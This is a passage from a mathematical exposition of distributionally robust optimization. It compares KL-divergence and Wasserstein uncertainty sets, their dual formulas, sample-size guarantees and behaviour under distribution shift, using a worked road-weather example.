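In their counterexample, the data are uniform on [−1, 1] and the decision x is a number between 0 and 1. For every radius r, they construct a loss, jointly continuous in the decision and the data, for which the bound fails with probability one: some decision has a true mean loss above its worst-case loss. The theorem uses reversed KL, with KL(P_N‖Q) ≤ r, and allows Q to be any distribution on [−1, 1]. For radii below log 2 (about 0.69), a single loss function is enough:

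$$\ell(x,\xi)=x^2\sin(\xi/x)\ \text{ for } x>0,\qquad \ell(0,\xi)=0,$$

where ξ is the data point. For each x, the loss is a wave along the data range. As x approaches zero, the wave becomes faster and flatter. Its positive and negative parts cancel, so the true mean loss is 0 for every decision.

Given any N samples, we can try x = 1/(2πk) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each time k increases by one, each sample moves along the wave's cycle by its own fixed step. With probability one, no rational relation links these steps, so a theorem from number theory guarantees that for some k all the samples lie close to a trough together, just as N clocks running at unrelated speeds will eventually all show almost the same time. At that x, every sample has a loss of almost −x².

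A reversed-KL set of radius r must leave at least exp(−r) of the mass on the samples. The most harmful choice moves the rest to a crest of the wave, where the loss is x². The worst-case loss is therefore about

$$x^2\,(1-e^{-r})-x^2\,e^{-r}=x^2\,(1-2e^{-r}),$$

which is negative whenever r is below log 2. At r = 0.1 it is about −0.81x², while the true mean is 0. Every decision has a true mean of 0, so the decision with the lowest worst-case loss also has a true mean above its bound. For larger radii, Liu and colleagues use a wave with deeper and narrower troughs. In that case, they prove only that the bound fails for some decision, which need not be the chosen one.

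A KL set in the usual order does even worse. Its members are all reweightings of the samples, so they all have a mean loss close to −x² at this x. The bound therefore fails for the sine loss at every radius, including those above log 2.

The sine loss satisfies the limit on how fast the loss can change with the decision, since a small change in x changes the loss by at most three times as much. It violates Lam's other condition, because the spread of the losses vanishes as x approaches zero. The safety margin is roughly proportional to this spread, so it vanishes too, and the bound has another chance to fail at each of infinitely many small values of x. All decisions are also equally good, which violates Duchi and colleagues' condition that the best decision be unique.

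The failure is certain, but for any jointly continuous loss on these bounded ranges, the shortfall tends to zero as N grows. This is because the sample means approach the true means uniformly over all decisions, and the worst-case loss is never below the sample mean. A modeller who can tolerate a small error therefore loses little, but no longer has the exponential guarantee. Liu and colleagues restore it with a smoothed KL divergence, which also lets the sample points move slightly.

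### When the test distribution changes too

These guarantees all concern the mean loss under P, the distribution that generated the samples. They account for sampling error but not for a test distribution that differs from P.

With 10,000 recorded drives in the training proportions, the worst-case loss at the 95% radius is about 1.92. If a tenth of the test drives are snowy, the test loss is 2.71. Recording a million drives lowers the worst-case loss to about 1.902, which is a more accurate limit for the training roads but no closer to the test loss.

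The fixed-radius set of Van Parys and colleagues can include some snow if snow is on the list. At r = 0.1, its worst-case loss approaches 2.75 as the sample grows, which exceeds 2.71. But if a fifth of the test drives are snowy, the test loss is 3.52, and the probability of disappointment tends to one instead of falling like exp(−0.1N). The modeller chose this radius to control sampling error, so any protection against a change in the weather is accidental.

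*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* makes the same criticism of DRO theory in general. Most existing guarantees require the radius to vanish as N grows, so they support using DRO against overfitting but do not cover shifts of a fixed size. A larger radius only loosens these guarantees, so they give a modeller who expects a shift no reason to increase it.

The paper's own bounds on the excess test loss use Wasserstein sets. For ordinary training, the bound grows linearly with the Wasserstein distance between the training and test distributions, and an example shows that this linear dependence cannot be improved. For DRO, the corresponding term uses the distance from the test distribution to the nearest distribution in the uncertainty set. A larger radius reduces this distance but increases a separate penalty for caution, so the best radius depends on the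 size of the shift.

Increasing the radius of a KL set cannot add positions that are missing from the sample. In the road example, every distribution in the set puts all its mass on positions 0, 1 and 2, while the all-snow distribution puts all its mass on position 4. The Wasserstein distance between them is therefore at least 2, however large the radius and however many drives the sample contains.

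## Wasserstein uncertainty sets

The Wasserstein distance, unlike a φ-divergence, depends on how far apart points are. It is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. An uncertainty set built on it can include distributions that put some probability on unseen points near the training data, while still limiting how much they put on remote points. The modeller has to choose how to measure the distance between points.

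### Transport plans

A transport plan specifies how much probability goes from each starting point to each destination. Formally, it is a joint distribution π of two points, Z₀ and Z, where Z₀ follows the training distribution P and Z follows Q. Kuhn and colleagues picture P and Q as two piles of sand and the plan as instructions for reshaping one into the other. If c(z, z₀) is the ground cost, the price of moving one unit of mass from z₀ to z, the cheapest plan costs

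$$W_c(Q,P)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{\pi}[c(Z,Z_0)].$$

The ground cost is often the distance between the two points raised to a power p ≥ 1. The p-th root of the total is then the Wasserstein distance of order p. The order below is 1 unless stated otherwise, so the ground cost on the roads is the difference in position.

The all-snow distribution allows only one transport plan, because all the probability has to end at position 4. The probability on dry roads moves 4 units, on wet roads 3 and on foggy roads 2, so the distance is 0.5·4 + 0.3·3 + 0.2·2 = 3.3.

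| Test distribution Q | Mean loss | KL(Q‖P) | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggier | 2.75 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| All fog | 4 | 1.61 | 1.30 |
| A tenth snow | 2.71 | ∞ | 0.33 |
| All snow | 10 | ∞ | 3.30 |

All four distances are finite because moving probability to a point adds the same amount to the distance whether or not that point has any training probability. The distance also grows with the proportion of snow, from 0.33 at 10% to 3.3 at 100%.

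The Wasserstein distance also distinguishes sleet at position 2.1 from floods at position 50. Moving a tenth of the mass to sleet, while keeping the other outcomes in the same proportions, gives a distance of 0.14, whereas moving it to floods gives 4.93. The total variation was 0.1 in both cases.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives a well-known example in which one distribution is uniform on a vertical segment of length 1 in the plane and the other is uniform on the same segment shifted sideways by θ. Every point has to move sideways by θ, and moving each one straight across is enough, so the Wasserstein distance is |θ|. Unless θ is zero, the segments share no points, so the KL divergence is infinite in both directions and the total variation is 1, however small the gap. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to train image generators by gradient descent, which needs a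 distance that shrinks as the generator improves. A modeller choosing the radius of an uncertainty set also needs a distance that shrinks as the distributions move closer together.

KL divergence and Wasserstein distance can rank distributions differently even when the KL divergence is finite. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) compares the grey-level histograms of three pictures: a low-contrast photograph, the true image behind it, and a version too dark to make out. Relative to the photograph, the KL divergence is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL set large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distances are 30.7 and 84.0, which correctly place the true image closer, because darkening the photograph shifts many grey levels much further than restoring its contrast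 does.

### The dual formula

As with KL, the search over distributions reduces to a search over one number, λ, which here is a price per unit of transport. Take any Q within radius r of P, and let π be its cheapest plan. Subtracting and adding λ times the ground cost gives

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\mathbb E_\pi[\ell(Z)-\lambda c(Z,Z_0)]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_\pi[c(Z,Z_0)]\ \le\ \mathbb E_P\Big[\sup_{z}\{\ell(z)-\lambda c(z,Z_0)\}\Big]+\lambda r.$$

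The inequality holds because no destination gives a higher value of loss minus λ times cost than the best destination for that starting point, and because the plan costs at most r. The right-hand side does not depend on Q, so every λ gives an upper bound for the whole set. The lowest of these bounds is the worst-case loss:

$$W(r)=\inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda r+\mathbb E_P\Big[\sup_{z}\{\ell(z)-\lambda c(z,Z_0)\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

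(For a set of order p and radius r, the first term is λrᵖ.)

The bound can be shown to be exact by moving each training point to the place where loss minus λ times ground cost is largest. When λ is high, no point moves. As λ falls, the best destinations lie farther away and the average cost rises. At some λ, the average cost either equals r or jumps past it. If it jumps, some points have two equally good destinations, and splitting their mass between the two can make the average cost exactly r. Gao and Kleywegt turn this argument into a proof for any measurable loss and any training distribution on a very general space. Blanchet and Murthy independently proved a similar result in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016), with more general ground costs but a continuity condition on the loss.

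In the road example with radius 0.3, λ = 3 gives the tightest bound. Dry and wet roads then stay as they are, with values of 1 and 2. A foggy road has a value of 4 whether it stays foggy or becomes snowy, since 10 − 3·2 = 4. The average value is 1.9, and adding 3·0.3 gives a worst-case loss of 2.8. The bound rises to 3.0 at λ = 2.5 and 3.1 at λ = 4.

The supremum here runs over every possible point, unlike the average in the KL formula, so the loss on snow affects the result. Raising that loss from 10 to 1,000 would raise the worst-case loss at radius 0.3 from 2.8 to 151.3. Wasserstein DRO can therefore distinguish the two models that had identical KL worst cases at every radius, and it selects the safer one even if the other is slightly better on fog.

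Using this information requires finding the worst-case location to which each training point could be moved. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* shows that this search becomes a finite convex programme when the loss is the largest of finitely many concave functions. With suitable norms and piecewise linear losses, it becomes a linear programme. These reformulations do not apply to neural networks, which lack the required structure.

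### The worst-case distribution

The worst-case distribution moves probability mass where doing so raises the loss most per unit of distance. Moving mass from fog to snow raises the loss by 6 over a distance of 2, or 3 per unit. Moving it from wet roads to snow raises the loss by 8 over a distance of 3, or about 2.67 per unit, and moving it from dry roads raises the loss by 9 over a distance of 4, or 2.25 per unit. With a transport budget of 0.3, a probability mass of 0.15 therefore moves from fog to snow. The probabilities of dry roads, wet roads, fog and snow become 0.5, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.15, and the mean loss is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 1.5 = 2.8.

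As the radius grows, probability in the worst case moves to snow, first from fog, then from wet roads and finally from dry roads. All the fog probability has moved by radius 0.4, where the worst-case loss is 3.1. The wet-road probability has moved by radius 1.3, where the loss is 5.5. At radius 3.3 all the probability is on snow and the loss is 10.

Gao and Kleywegt prove that this pattern is general. For N equally weighted samples, if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one supported on at most N + 1 points. It moves each sample whole to a best destination, except for at most one sample, whose mass it splits between two. Suppose the training data are five dry drives, three wet and two foggy. At radius 0.3, one foggy drive becomes snowy and the other's mass is split in half. A KL worst case leaves every drive in place and changes only the weights.

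The same greedy procedure gives the worst-case failure rate. If a model fails only on snow, the procedure converts the roads closest to snow first, and the failure rate reaches 15% at radius 0.3. The worst-case failure rate over a KL set is zero at every finite radius.

Sometimes no distribution attains the worst-case loss. For example, the loss √(1 + z²) on the whole line has a slope that is below 1 everywhere but approaches 1 far from the origin. Moving a smaller mass farther away, with mass times distance held fixed, therefore raises the expected loss more. The worst-case loss is the mean training loss plus r, and distributions in the set come arbitrarily close to it without reaching it.

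### When the worst-case loss is infinite

The worst-case loss is infinite when the loss grows faster than the ground cost. Suppose the loss is z² and the ground cost is the distance. Moving a mass of r/D over a distance D has a transport cost of r for any D, but it raises the mean loss by roughly (r/D)·D² = rD, which grows without limit as D increases.

Gao and Kleywegt define the growth rate as the limiting ratio of loss increase to ground cost as points move farther away. If the growth rate is infinite, the worst-case loss is infinite at every positive radius. They advise choosing a Wasserstein order at least as high as the power at which the loss grows. With order 2 and radius r, the worst-case mean of z² is (m + r)², where m is the root mean square of z under the training distribution. On a bounded space, a loss with an upper limit always has a finite worst case.

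The KL worst case is infinite under a different condition, when the training losses have a heavy tail. Suppose z is Pareto-distributed, exceeding x with probability 1/x², and the loss is z itself. The KL worst case is then infinite at every positive radius, while the Wasserstein worst case is the mean plus the radius, 2 + r. If z is instead a standard Gaussian and the loss is z², the KL worst case is finite and the order-1 Wasserstein worst case is infinite. Unlike unrestricted reversed-KL and total variation sets, a Wasserstein set gives a finite worst case for an unbounded loss if the loss grows no faster than the ground cost.

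### A penalty on steep losses

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its value changes by at most L times the distance between any two points. If the loss has this property, moving mass at a total cost of r can raise the mean loss by at most Lr. It follows that

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \mathbb E_P[\ell]+L\,W_1(Q,P)\quad\text{for every } Q,$$

and the worst-case loss at radius r is at most the training loss plus Lr. For order 1 there is also a converse, known as Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality: the distance between two distributions is the largest difference in mean that any function with constant 1 can have between them. On the roads, position itself is such a function. Its mean is 0.7 in training and 4 on the all-snow test, and the difference is again 3.3.

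The road loss is steepest between fog and snow, where it rises by 3 per unit, so L is 3. The bound 1.9 + 3r is exact up to radius 0.4. At radius 3.3 it gives 11.8, compared with an exact value of 10.

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, states when the bound is exact at every radius: the space must be unbounded, and the loss must reach its steepest slope in the limit far from the data. Logistic regression is the standard example. If labels cannot change, the loss of a linear classifier with coefficients θ has a slope of at most ‖θ‖ in the input, for the norm that matches the ground cost, and Wasserstein DRO minimises

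$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\theta,Z_i)+r\,\|\theta\|.$$

Statisticians had used penalties of this form for decades to prevent overfitting. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the equivalence also holds for many other linear models, including some with non-convex losses.

For order 2 and a smooth loss, Gao shows that the worst-case loss is approximately the training loss plus r times the root mean square of the gradient at the training points, with an error at most proportional to r². This penalty depends on the gradient only at the training points, so at a small radius, order-2 DRO prevents the loss from rising steeply near those points and relies on smoothness farther away.

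*First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) uses the Lipschitz inequality to bound the loss of an ordinarily trained model when the test distribution lies within a given transport cost of the training distribution, so this guarantee does not require DRO. DRO still helps because it favours a flatter model, whose loss rises less under the same shift.

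### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a model robust by perturbing each training input to raise its loss and training on the result. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, derive a version of this procedure from the dual formula, fixing λ in advance instead of the radius. Each step draws a training point, moves it towards the maximum of loss minus λ times ground cost, and updates the model at the resulting point.

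Gradient ascent works if λ is large enough. Suppose the ground cost is half the squared distance, and the gradient of the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance. For λ above K, the function is strictly concave, so gradient ascent finds its single maximum. By the dual formula, λr plus the average of these maxima is an upper bound on the worst-case loss at any radius r, so the result comes with a certificate. Training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

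But a large λ means a small radius. Sinha and colleagues offer efficient guarantees only for small to moderate robustness, and their experiments succeed mainly against perturbations too small for a person to notice. With a smaller λ, the function may have many peaks, and the climb can end on one close to the training point even if a much worse point lies farther away. For ReLU networks, a common type whose loss has kinks, finding the true maximum is NP-hard. The method therefore protects well against noise on a foggy image, but its search may never reach a snowy one.

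Most adversarial training limits how far each input can move, rather than the average distance. This is a limit on the Wasserstein distance of infinite order, which depends only on the longest move. In the road example, a limit of 1 allows dry roads to become wet and wet roads to become foggy but leaves foggy roads unchanged, for a loss of 3.0. Snow becomes possible only at a limit of 2, where the loss jumps to 5.2. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) finds close links between adversarial training and Wasserstein sets, but no comparably strong link for φ-divergences.

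### The ground cost is an assumption

The modeller chose position 4 for snow by judging how far snow is from fog. The training data don't determine this number, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Position of snow | Distance of all snow from training | Worst-case loss at radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.17 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 2.80 |
| 20 | 19.3 | 2.50 |

With snow at position 20, the worst case at radius 0.3 contains no snow. Every wet road becomes foggy instead, as would happen if snow were not on the list of possible roads. The model and the true test loss of 10 are the same in all three rows.

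The order of the Wasserstein distance also affects the worst-case loss. Suppose snow is back at position 4 and floods are added at position 50 with a loss of 1,000. At order 1 and radius 0.3, the worst case moves 0.6% of the mass from fog to floods, which raises the loss to 8.1. Order 1 allows a small mass to move this far because the transport cost grows only in proportion to the distance. At order 2, the transport cost from fog to floods is 48², or 2,304, per unit of mass, and the worst-case loss at the same radius is 2.08.

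An order-2 Wasserstein set can even include a complete change of support without its worst case putting any weight on floods. The order-2 distance from the training distribution to the all-snow distribution is √11.5, about 3.39. At that radius, the all-snow distribution is the worst case, with a loss of 10. A φ-divergence set that included it would also include the all-floods distribution, so the worst-case loss would be 1,000. An order-1 Wasserstein set needs a radius of 3.3 to include the all-snow distribution, and its worst-case loss is then 70.4.

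A poor ground cost can undo these advantages. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance when the ground cost is 1 between any two different points. Sleet and floods are then indistinguishable again.

For images, a common choice is the Euclidean distance between pixel values. In a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, darkening every pixel by 0.1, as at dusk, moves the image a distance of 10. Painting a black patch of 10 by 10 pixels white also moves it 10, and that patch may have been the only sign of a pedestrian. An uncertainty set large enough to allow this darkening in every image therefore also allows the pedestrian to be erased. If the image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every pixel from 0 to 1 or back. This moves it a distance of 100, the largest possible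 between two such images. A radius that covers this harmless shift covers every distribution of images, and DRO becomes worst-case optimisation over all of them.

Labels raise a similar problem, because each data point includes one and the ground cost must also cover changes to it. Sinha and colleagues make this cost infinite when guarding only against changes to the inputs. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) notes that an infinite cost assumes no shift in the corresponding part of the data. Here, the label proportions cannot change. If 10% of the training labels are "stop", a test distribution with 11% is infinitely far away.

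In the road example, suppose the right action is "continue" on dry, wet and foggy roads and "stop" on snow. The training data then contain only the label "continue". With an infinite label cost, every test distribution with correctly labelled snow lies outside the set at any finite radius, just as with KL. The set does contain snow, but with the label "continue", because foggy drives keep their label when they are moved to snow. Training against this set can teach the model to continue on snow.

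A low label cost causes the opposite problem. If changing a label costs 1 and the radius is 0.3, the uncertainty set includes distributions in which 30% of the labels are flipped and no input has moved. The worst-case failure rate of every classifier is then at least 30 percentage points above its training failure rate, or 100% if the training failure rate is above 70%. A useful label cost lies between these extremes and depends on how labels change in the application.

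### The loss between seen and unseen points

Even with a sensible ground cost, the accuracy of the computed worst-case loss depends on how well the modeller knows the loss away from the data. Among the three training roads, the steepest slope of the loss is 2, between wet and foggy. A modeller who took this as the Lipschitz constant would compute a limit of 1.9 + 2·0.3 = 2.5 at radius 0.3, below the correct value of 2.8. If the loss on snow were 1,000, the correct value would be 151.3, but the computed limit would still be 2.5.

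In a supervised problem, how quickly the loss changes across inputs depends on both the model's output and the correct answer. The modeller can examine how quickly the output changes, since the model can be evaluated at any input, but how quickly the correct answer changes is a fact about the world. If the right action changes abruptly where snow begins, a smooth model has a steep loss there, and limiting the model's slope does not help.

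Limiting the slope of a neural network is hard. Arjovsky and colleagues needed a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant to estimate the Wasserstein distance. They kept every weight between −0.01 and 0.01, but called this a clearly terrible way to enforce the constraint. A loose limit slowed training, and a tight one could make the gradients vanish in deep networks.

### A radius that reaches the test distribution

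A Wasserstein set contains the test distribution only if its radius is at least the distance between the training and test distributions. When a tenth of the test data is snow, this distance is 0.33, so a set of radius 0.3 does not contain the test distribution, although its worst-case loss of 2.8 happens to exceed the test loss of 2.71. When all the test data are snow, the radius must be at least 3.3, which is eleven times 0.3.

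Modellers usually choose the radius by cross-validation, holding back part of the training data and picking the radius that gives the lowest loss on it. The held-back drives include no snow, so this measures how much caution helps against sampling error. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) tracks three radii for samples of 10 to 10,000: the cross-validated radius, the radius that minimises the test loss, and the smallest radius at which the worst-case loss bounds the test loss in at least 95% of trials. The test data come from the same distribution as the training data, so even the radius that minimises the test loss does not account for a shift.

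Choosing a very large radius to be safe can leave the training data with little influence on the decision. Kuhn and colleagues recount a result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal that, as the radius of the Wasserstein set grows without limit, the best portfolio strategy is to divide the money equally among all available assets, whatever their past returns.

### Coverage in high dimensions

When the set is centred on the empirical distribution of N training samples, its radius must also allow for sampling error. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* chooses the radius so that the set contains the training distribution with high probability. For d-dimensional data with d > 2, such a radius can shrink no faster than N^(−1/d).

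Geometry causes this slow rate. Suppose P is uniform on a cube of side 1 in d dimensions. The points within distance s of at least one of the N samples fill a volume of at most CNsᵈ, for some constant C that doesn't depend on N or s. If s is a small enough multiple of N^(−1/d), this volume is less than half the cube. At least half of P's mass then lies farther than s from every sample, so any transport plan between P and the samples must move that mass farther than s.

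Halving the radius therefore takes 2ᵈ times as many samples, about a thousand times as many in 10 dimensions and a million times in 20. An image has thousands of dimensions, so in practice the radius hardly shrinks. *Concave Certificates* (2026), which bounds the gap between training loss and true loss through a transport budget, needs a budget that shrinks at the same rate, N to the power −1/d.

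Gao replies that the worst-case loss can exceed the true mean loss even if the set does not contain P, as with small KL sets around a sample. The sample mean of a loss typically errs by the loss's standard deviation divided by √N. The worst case adds about r times the loss's variation, measured by its Lipschitz constant at order 1 and by its typical gradient at order 2. If a loss with little variation also has a small standard deviation, a radius proportional to 1/√N, which is 0.001 for a million samples, is enough in any dimension. Gao proves that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case loss is then at least the true mean loss for all models at once, apart from an error of order 1/N.

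The link between variation and standard deviation requires conditions on P. Suppose the data form two separate clusters, and the loss is flat within each but higher in one of them. The gradient of the loss is zero at every sample, but the sample mean of the loss still depends on how many samples fall in each cluster. In an order-2 Wasserstein ball with radius proportional to 1/√N, only about 1/N of the mass can move between the clusters, which is too little to offset an error of order 1/√N in the mean loss.

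Earlier work by Blanchet and co-authors reached the 1/√N rate, but only in the limit of large N with the dimension held fixed. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) avoids the dimension problem for decision rules that are linear in the data, up to a constant. One reason is that the loss of such a rule depends on the data only through a single weighted sum, and a sample approximates the distribution of a single number well.

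Later results remove the extra error term. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) proves that the worst-case loss is an exact upper bound with high probability for general classes of models. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extends this to arbitrary ground costs and nonsmooth neural networks.

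These theorems also have conditions. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), which uses Le and Malick's theorem to audit the fairness of classifiers, lists a bounded space, continuous losses from a class that is not too rich, and a positive critical radius. Each model has an average cost of moving all the training mass to where its loss is highest, and the critical radius is the smallest of these costs over the class. It is 3.3 for the road loss. A model with the same loss everywhere has a cost of zero, so the theorem does not apply to a class that includes one. The theorem requires more samples as the critical radius shrinks.

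### What the faster rate leaves out

Gao's guarantee covers sampling error but not distribution shift. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* finds the same limit in vanishing-radius guarantees generally. With 10,000 drives in the training proportions, a radius of 1/√N is 0.01, and the worst-case loss on the roads is 1.93. A test distribution that is one-tenth snow is still 0.33 away and has a loss of 2.71.

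To cover a shift, the modeller has to add its size to the radius. If the sample lies within Wasserstein distance a of the training distribution, and the test distribution lies within distance s of the training distribution, then by the triangle inequality a set of radius a + s around the sample contains the test distribution. This use of a brings back the dimension problem. Azizian and colleagues report that their guarantees, which avoid that problem, can also cover shifts at test time. With either approach, the modeller still has to supply s, and the radius must be at least as large as the shift no matter how many samples there are.

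Unlabelled test inputs can help to estimate s, but this gets harder as the dimension d grows, because two samples of size N from the same distribution lie at a distance of order N^(−1/d) from each other. In 20 dimensions with a million points in each sample, a shift much smaller than about half a unit is therefore hard to distinguish from sampling noise by comparing the two samples directly. The faster rate does not require measuring how far the sample is from the distribution behind it, but a modeller who expects a shift has to measure or assume a distance of this kind.

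## Sets that both reweight and move data points

In *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Li distinguishes between errors in the likelihood of outcomes and errors in the outcomes themselves when modelling future data. A KL set allows only for errors in likelihood, while a Wasserstein set can allow for both, but it measures a change in likelihood by how far apart the outcomes are.

The Wasserstein distance can be unreasonably large for a shift that only reweights the training data. Suppose a tenth of the training drives are on flooded roads, at position 50, and the rest follow the usual proportions of dry, wet and foggy roads. A rainy year that doubles the share of floods has a KL divergence of only 0.044 from training. Its Wasserstein distance is 4.93, more than the 3.3 it took to turn every drive in the original training data into a snowy one. If the distance between different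 labels is set to infinity, a rise in "stop" labels from 10% to 11% has an infinite Wasserstein distance but a KL divergence of about 0.0005.

Limiting both quantities for the same test distribution does not help. Shen and colleagues limited a weighted sum of the two, and their set still excluded every unobserved scenario. The methods below instead use an intermediate distribution, with one step that moves probability to new points and a separate step that reweights.

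### Two budgets on the roads

The order of moving and reweighting data points makes a large difference. With a Wasserstein budget of 0.3 and a KL budget of 0.1, one option is to move P to some distribution M within distance 0.3, and then reweight M to any Q with KL(Q‖M) ≤ 0.1. The other is to reweight P first and then move the result.

| Set | Snow in the worst case | Worst-case loss | Worst-case loss with floods on the list |
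|---|---|---|---|
| KL only, 0.1 | 0 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Wasserstein only, 0.3 | 15% | 2.80 | 8.1 |
| Reweight, then move | 15% | 3.34 | 8.7 |
| Move, then reweight | 33% | 4.34 | 69 |

(The last column adds floods at position 50 with a loss of 1,000. They are absent from training.)

If reweighting comes first, it raises the share of fog from 20% to about 38%. Transport then moves 0.15 of the mass from fog to snow, as it would have without the reweighting. The two increases in loss, 0.54 and 0.90, add to 1.44.

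If moving comes first, 15% of the mass is already on snow when the reweighting starts. Snow has the highest loss, so the exponential tilt raises its share more than any other road's, to 33%. The effect is proportionally larger for floods. The transport budget can move only 0.6% of the mass that far, but reweighting within the KL budget then multiplies that share by about eleven.

The order also determines whether the set can contain the all-snow distribution. If moving comes first, a transport budget of 0.3 can put a probability of up to 0.15 on snow, and a KL radius of log(1/0.15), or 1.90, is then enough. If reweighting comes first, no KL radius is enough, because even with all the mass on fog, moving it to snow would take 2 units of transport, which exceeds the budget. A modeller who wants the transport budget to limit how far the data can move should therefore reweight first.

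### KL smoothed by a small move

Liu and colleagues move first, for a statistical reason. Their counterexample showed that a reversed-KL set around a continuous sample can fail to bound the true loss for every decision at once. They repair it by allowing the sample to shift slightly before applying the divergence:

$$D^{\varepsilon}(P_N,Q)=\inf_{M}\big\{\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,Q)\ :\ W(P_N,M)\le\varepsilon\big\}.$$

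The uncertainty set contains every Q for which this quantity is at most r. The distribution that the infimum ranges over is the first argument of the divergence, so the divergence is reversed KL.

A grid shows why such a small change is enough. Suppose the range of the data is divided into cells no wider than ε. Let M match the sample's frequency in each cell, but spread that frequency within the cell as the true distribution P does. Turning the sample into M moves no probability farther than ε. KL(M‖P) then depends only on how the observed cell frequencies differ from the true cell probabilities. Because the cells form a finite list, the bound for finite lists applies, and the chance that KL(M‖P) exceeds r falls exponentially with N. The set therefore contains P with a probability that approaches 1 as N grows, which no unsmoothed set of useful radius can achieve for continuous data.

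If the uncertainty set contains P, its worst-case expected loss is at least the expected loss under P for every decision at once. Unlike Lam's guarantee, this one requires no conditions on the complexity of the loss functions, so it also covers the wave-shaped loss from the counterexample. The crests and troughs of that loss get closer together as the decision x approaches zero, so for small enough x a shift of ε can move every sample from a trough to a crest.

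It needs a condition on the data instead. Liu and colleagues prove an explicit bound for a variant that replaces the Wasserstein distance with the Lévy-Prokhorov distance. A Lévy-Prokhorov budget of ε lets all the mass move by up to ε and lets a share ε of it move anywhere. The probability that the bound fails for some decision is then at most

$$\Big(\frac{8}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{C}e^{-rN},$$

where C is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the range of the data. For a single reading between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1 and r = 0.1, C is 10, and about 470 samples bring the probability below 5%. For two such readings the bound needs more than 5,600 samples, and for ten it needs more than 10¹⁴. The curse of dimensionality has moved from the radius to the sample size.

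Other repairs also have drawbacks. One blurs both the sample and the candidate distribution with Gaussian noise before comparing them. The coverage guarantee that Liu and colleagues report for this method has an error term proportional to exp(w²/ε²)/N, where w is the width of the data range and ε is the standard deviation of the noise. At w = 1 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee is useful only with more than e¹⁰⁰ samples. A plain Wasserstein set can also achieve the exponential guarantee for all distributions, but only if its radius is at least 1 − exp(−r) times the width of the range. At r = 0.1, that is 9.5% of the range, however many samples there are.

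As ε shrinks to zero, the smoothed set shrinks to the reversed-KL set, and its worst-case loss approaches the lowest value that any rule with the exponential guarantee can produce. This is a reason to make ε tiny, but Liu and colleagues warn against relying on that when the class of losses is complex, because they expect the result to become highly sensitive to ε.

The worst-case loss has a dual formula, which extends the one for general φ-divergences. With γ as the price of transport and g as the growth constant, it is

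$$\inf_{\lambda_0,\ \lambda\ge0,\ \gamma\ge0}\Big\{\lambda_0+\lambda r+\gamma\varepsilon+\mathbb E_{P_N}\Big[\sup_z\Big\{\lambda\,\varphi^*\Big(\frac{\ell(z)-\lambda_0}{\lambda}\Big)-\gamma\,\|z-Z\|\Big\}\Big]\Big\}$$

subject to λ₀ + λg ≥ sup ℓ, as before. The search for a destination z uses the loss after φ* has inflated it, which is why moving first favours extreme points so strongly. In the reverse order, the search uses the plain loss, and φ* acts on the result. According to Liu and colleagues, neither problem is much harder than an ordinary φ-divergence or Wasserstein problem, provided that one can find the largest loss within a given distance of each sample. For neural networks, that proviso is the hard part.

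The smoothed set protects against support shift less selectively than its use of distance suggests. Its second step, as in any reversed-KL set, can put mass on any listed point, however far that point is from the training data. With floods on the list, the worst-case loss at r = 0.1 is at least 96.9 for every ε.

Liu and colleagues prove that restricting the second step to reweightings of M, which might seem to prevent this, changes nothing when the smoothing is Lévy-Prokhorov and the centre is a sample. The first step can already place a tiny amount of mass anywhere, and the second can increase it.

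### One radius for both steps

In Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, reweighting comes first, and one budget pays for both steps. The divergence is

$$D^c(Q\,\|\,P)=\inf_{\eta}\big\{D(\eta\,\|\,P)+C(\eta,Q)\big\},$$

where D is a divergence such as KL, C is the cheapest transport cost for a chosen ground cost c, and η is the intermediate distribution. Since η may equal Q or P, D^c is never larger than the divergence alone or the transport cost alone.

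| Test distribution | KL | Wasserstein | Combined, D^c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggier | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| All fog | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.97 |
| A tenth snow | ∞ | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| All snow | ∞ | 3.30 | 2.97 |

To reach 10% snow, the smallest combined change first raises the share of fog from 20% to 28%, a KL divergence of 0.018, and then moves 10% of the total probability mass from fog to snow, a transport distance of 0.2. Taking the snow from all three training roads in proportion to their shares would require a transport distance of 0.33.

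The dual for KL still has only one variable. As in the Wasserstein dual, define the loss of a training point after its best move as

$$\ell_\lambda(z_0)=\sup_z\{\ell(z)-\lambda c(z_0,z)\}.$$

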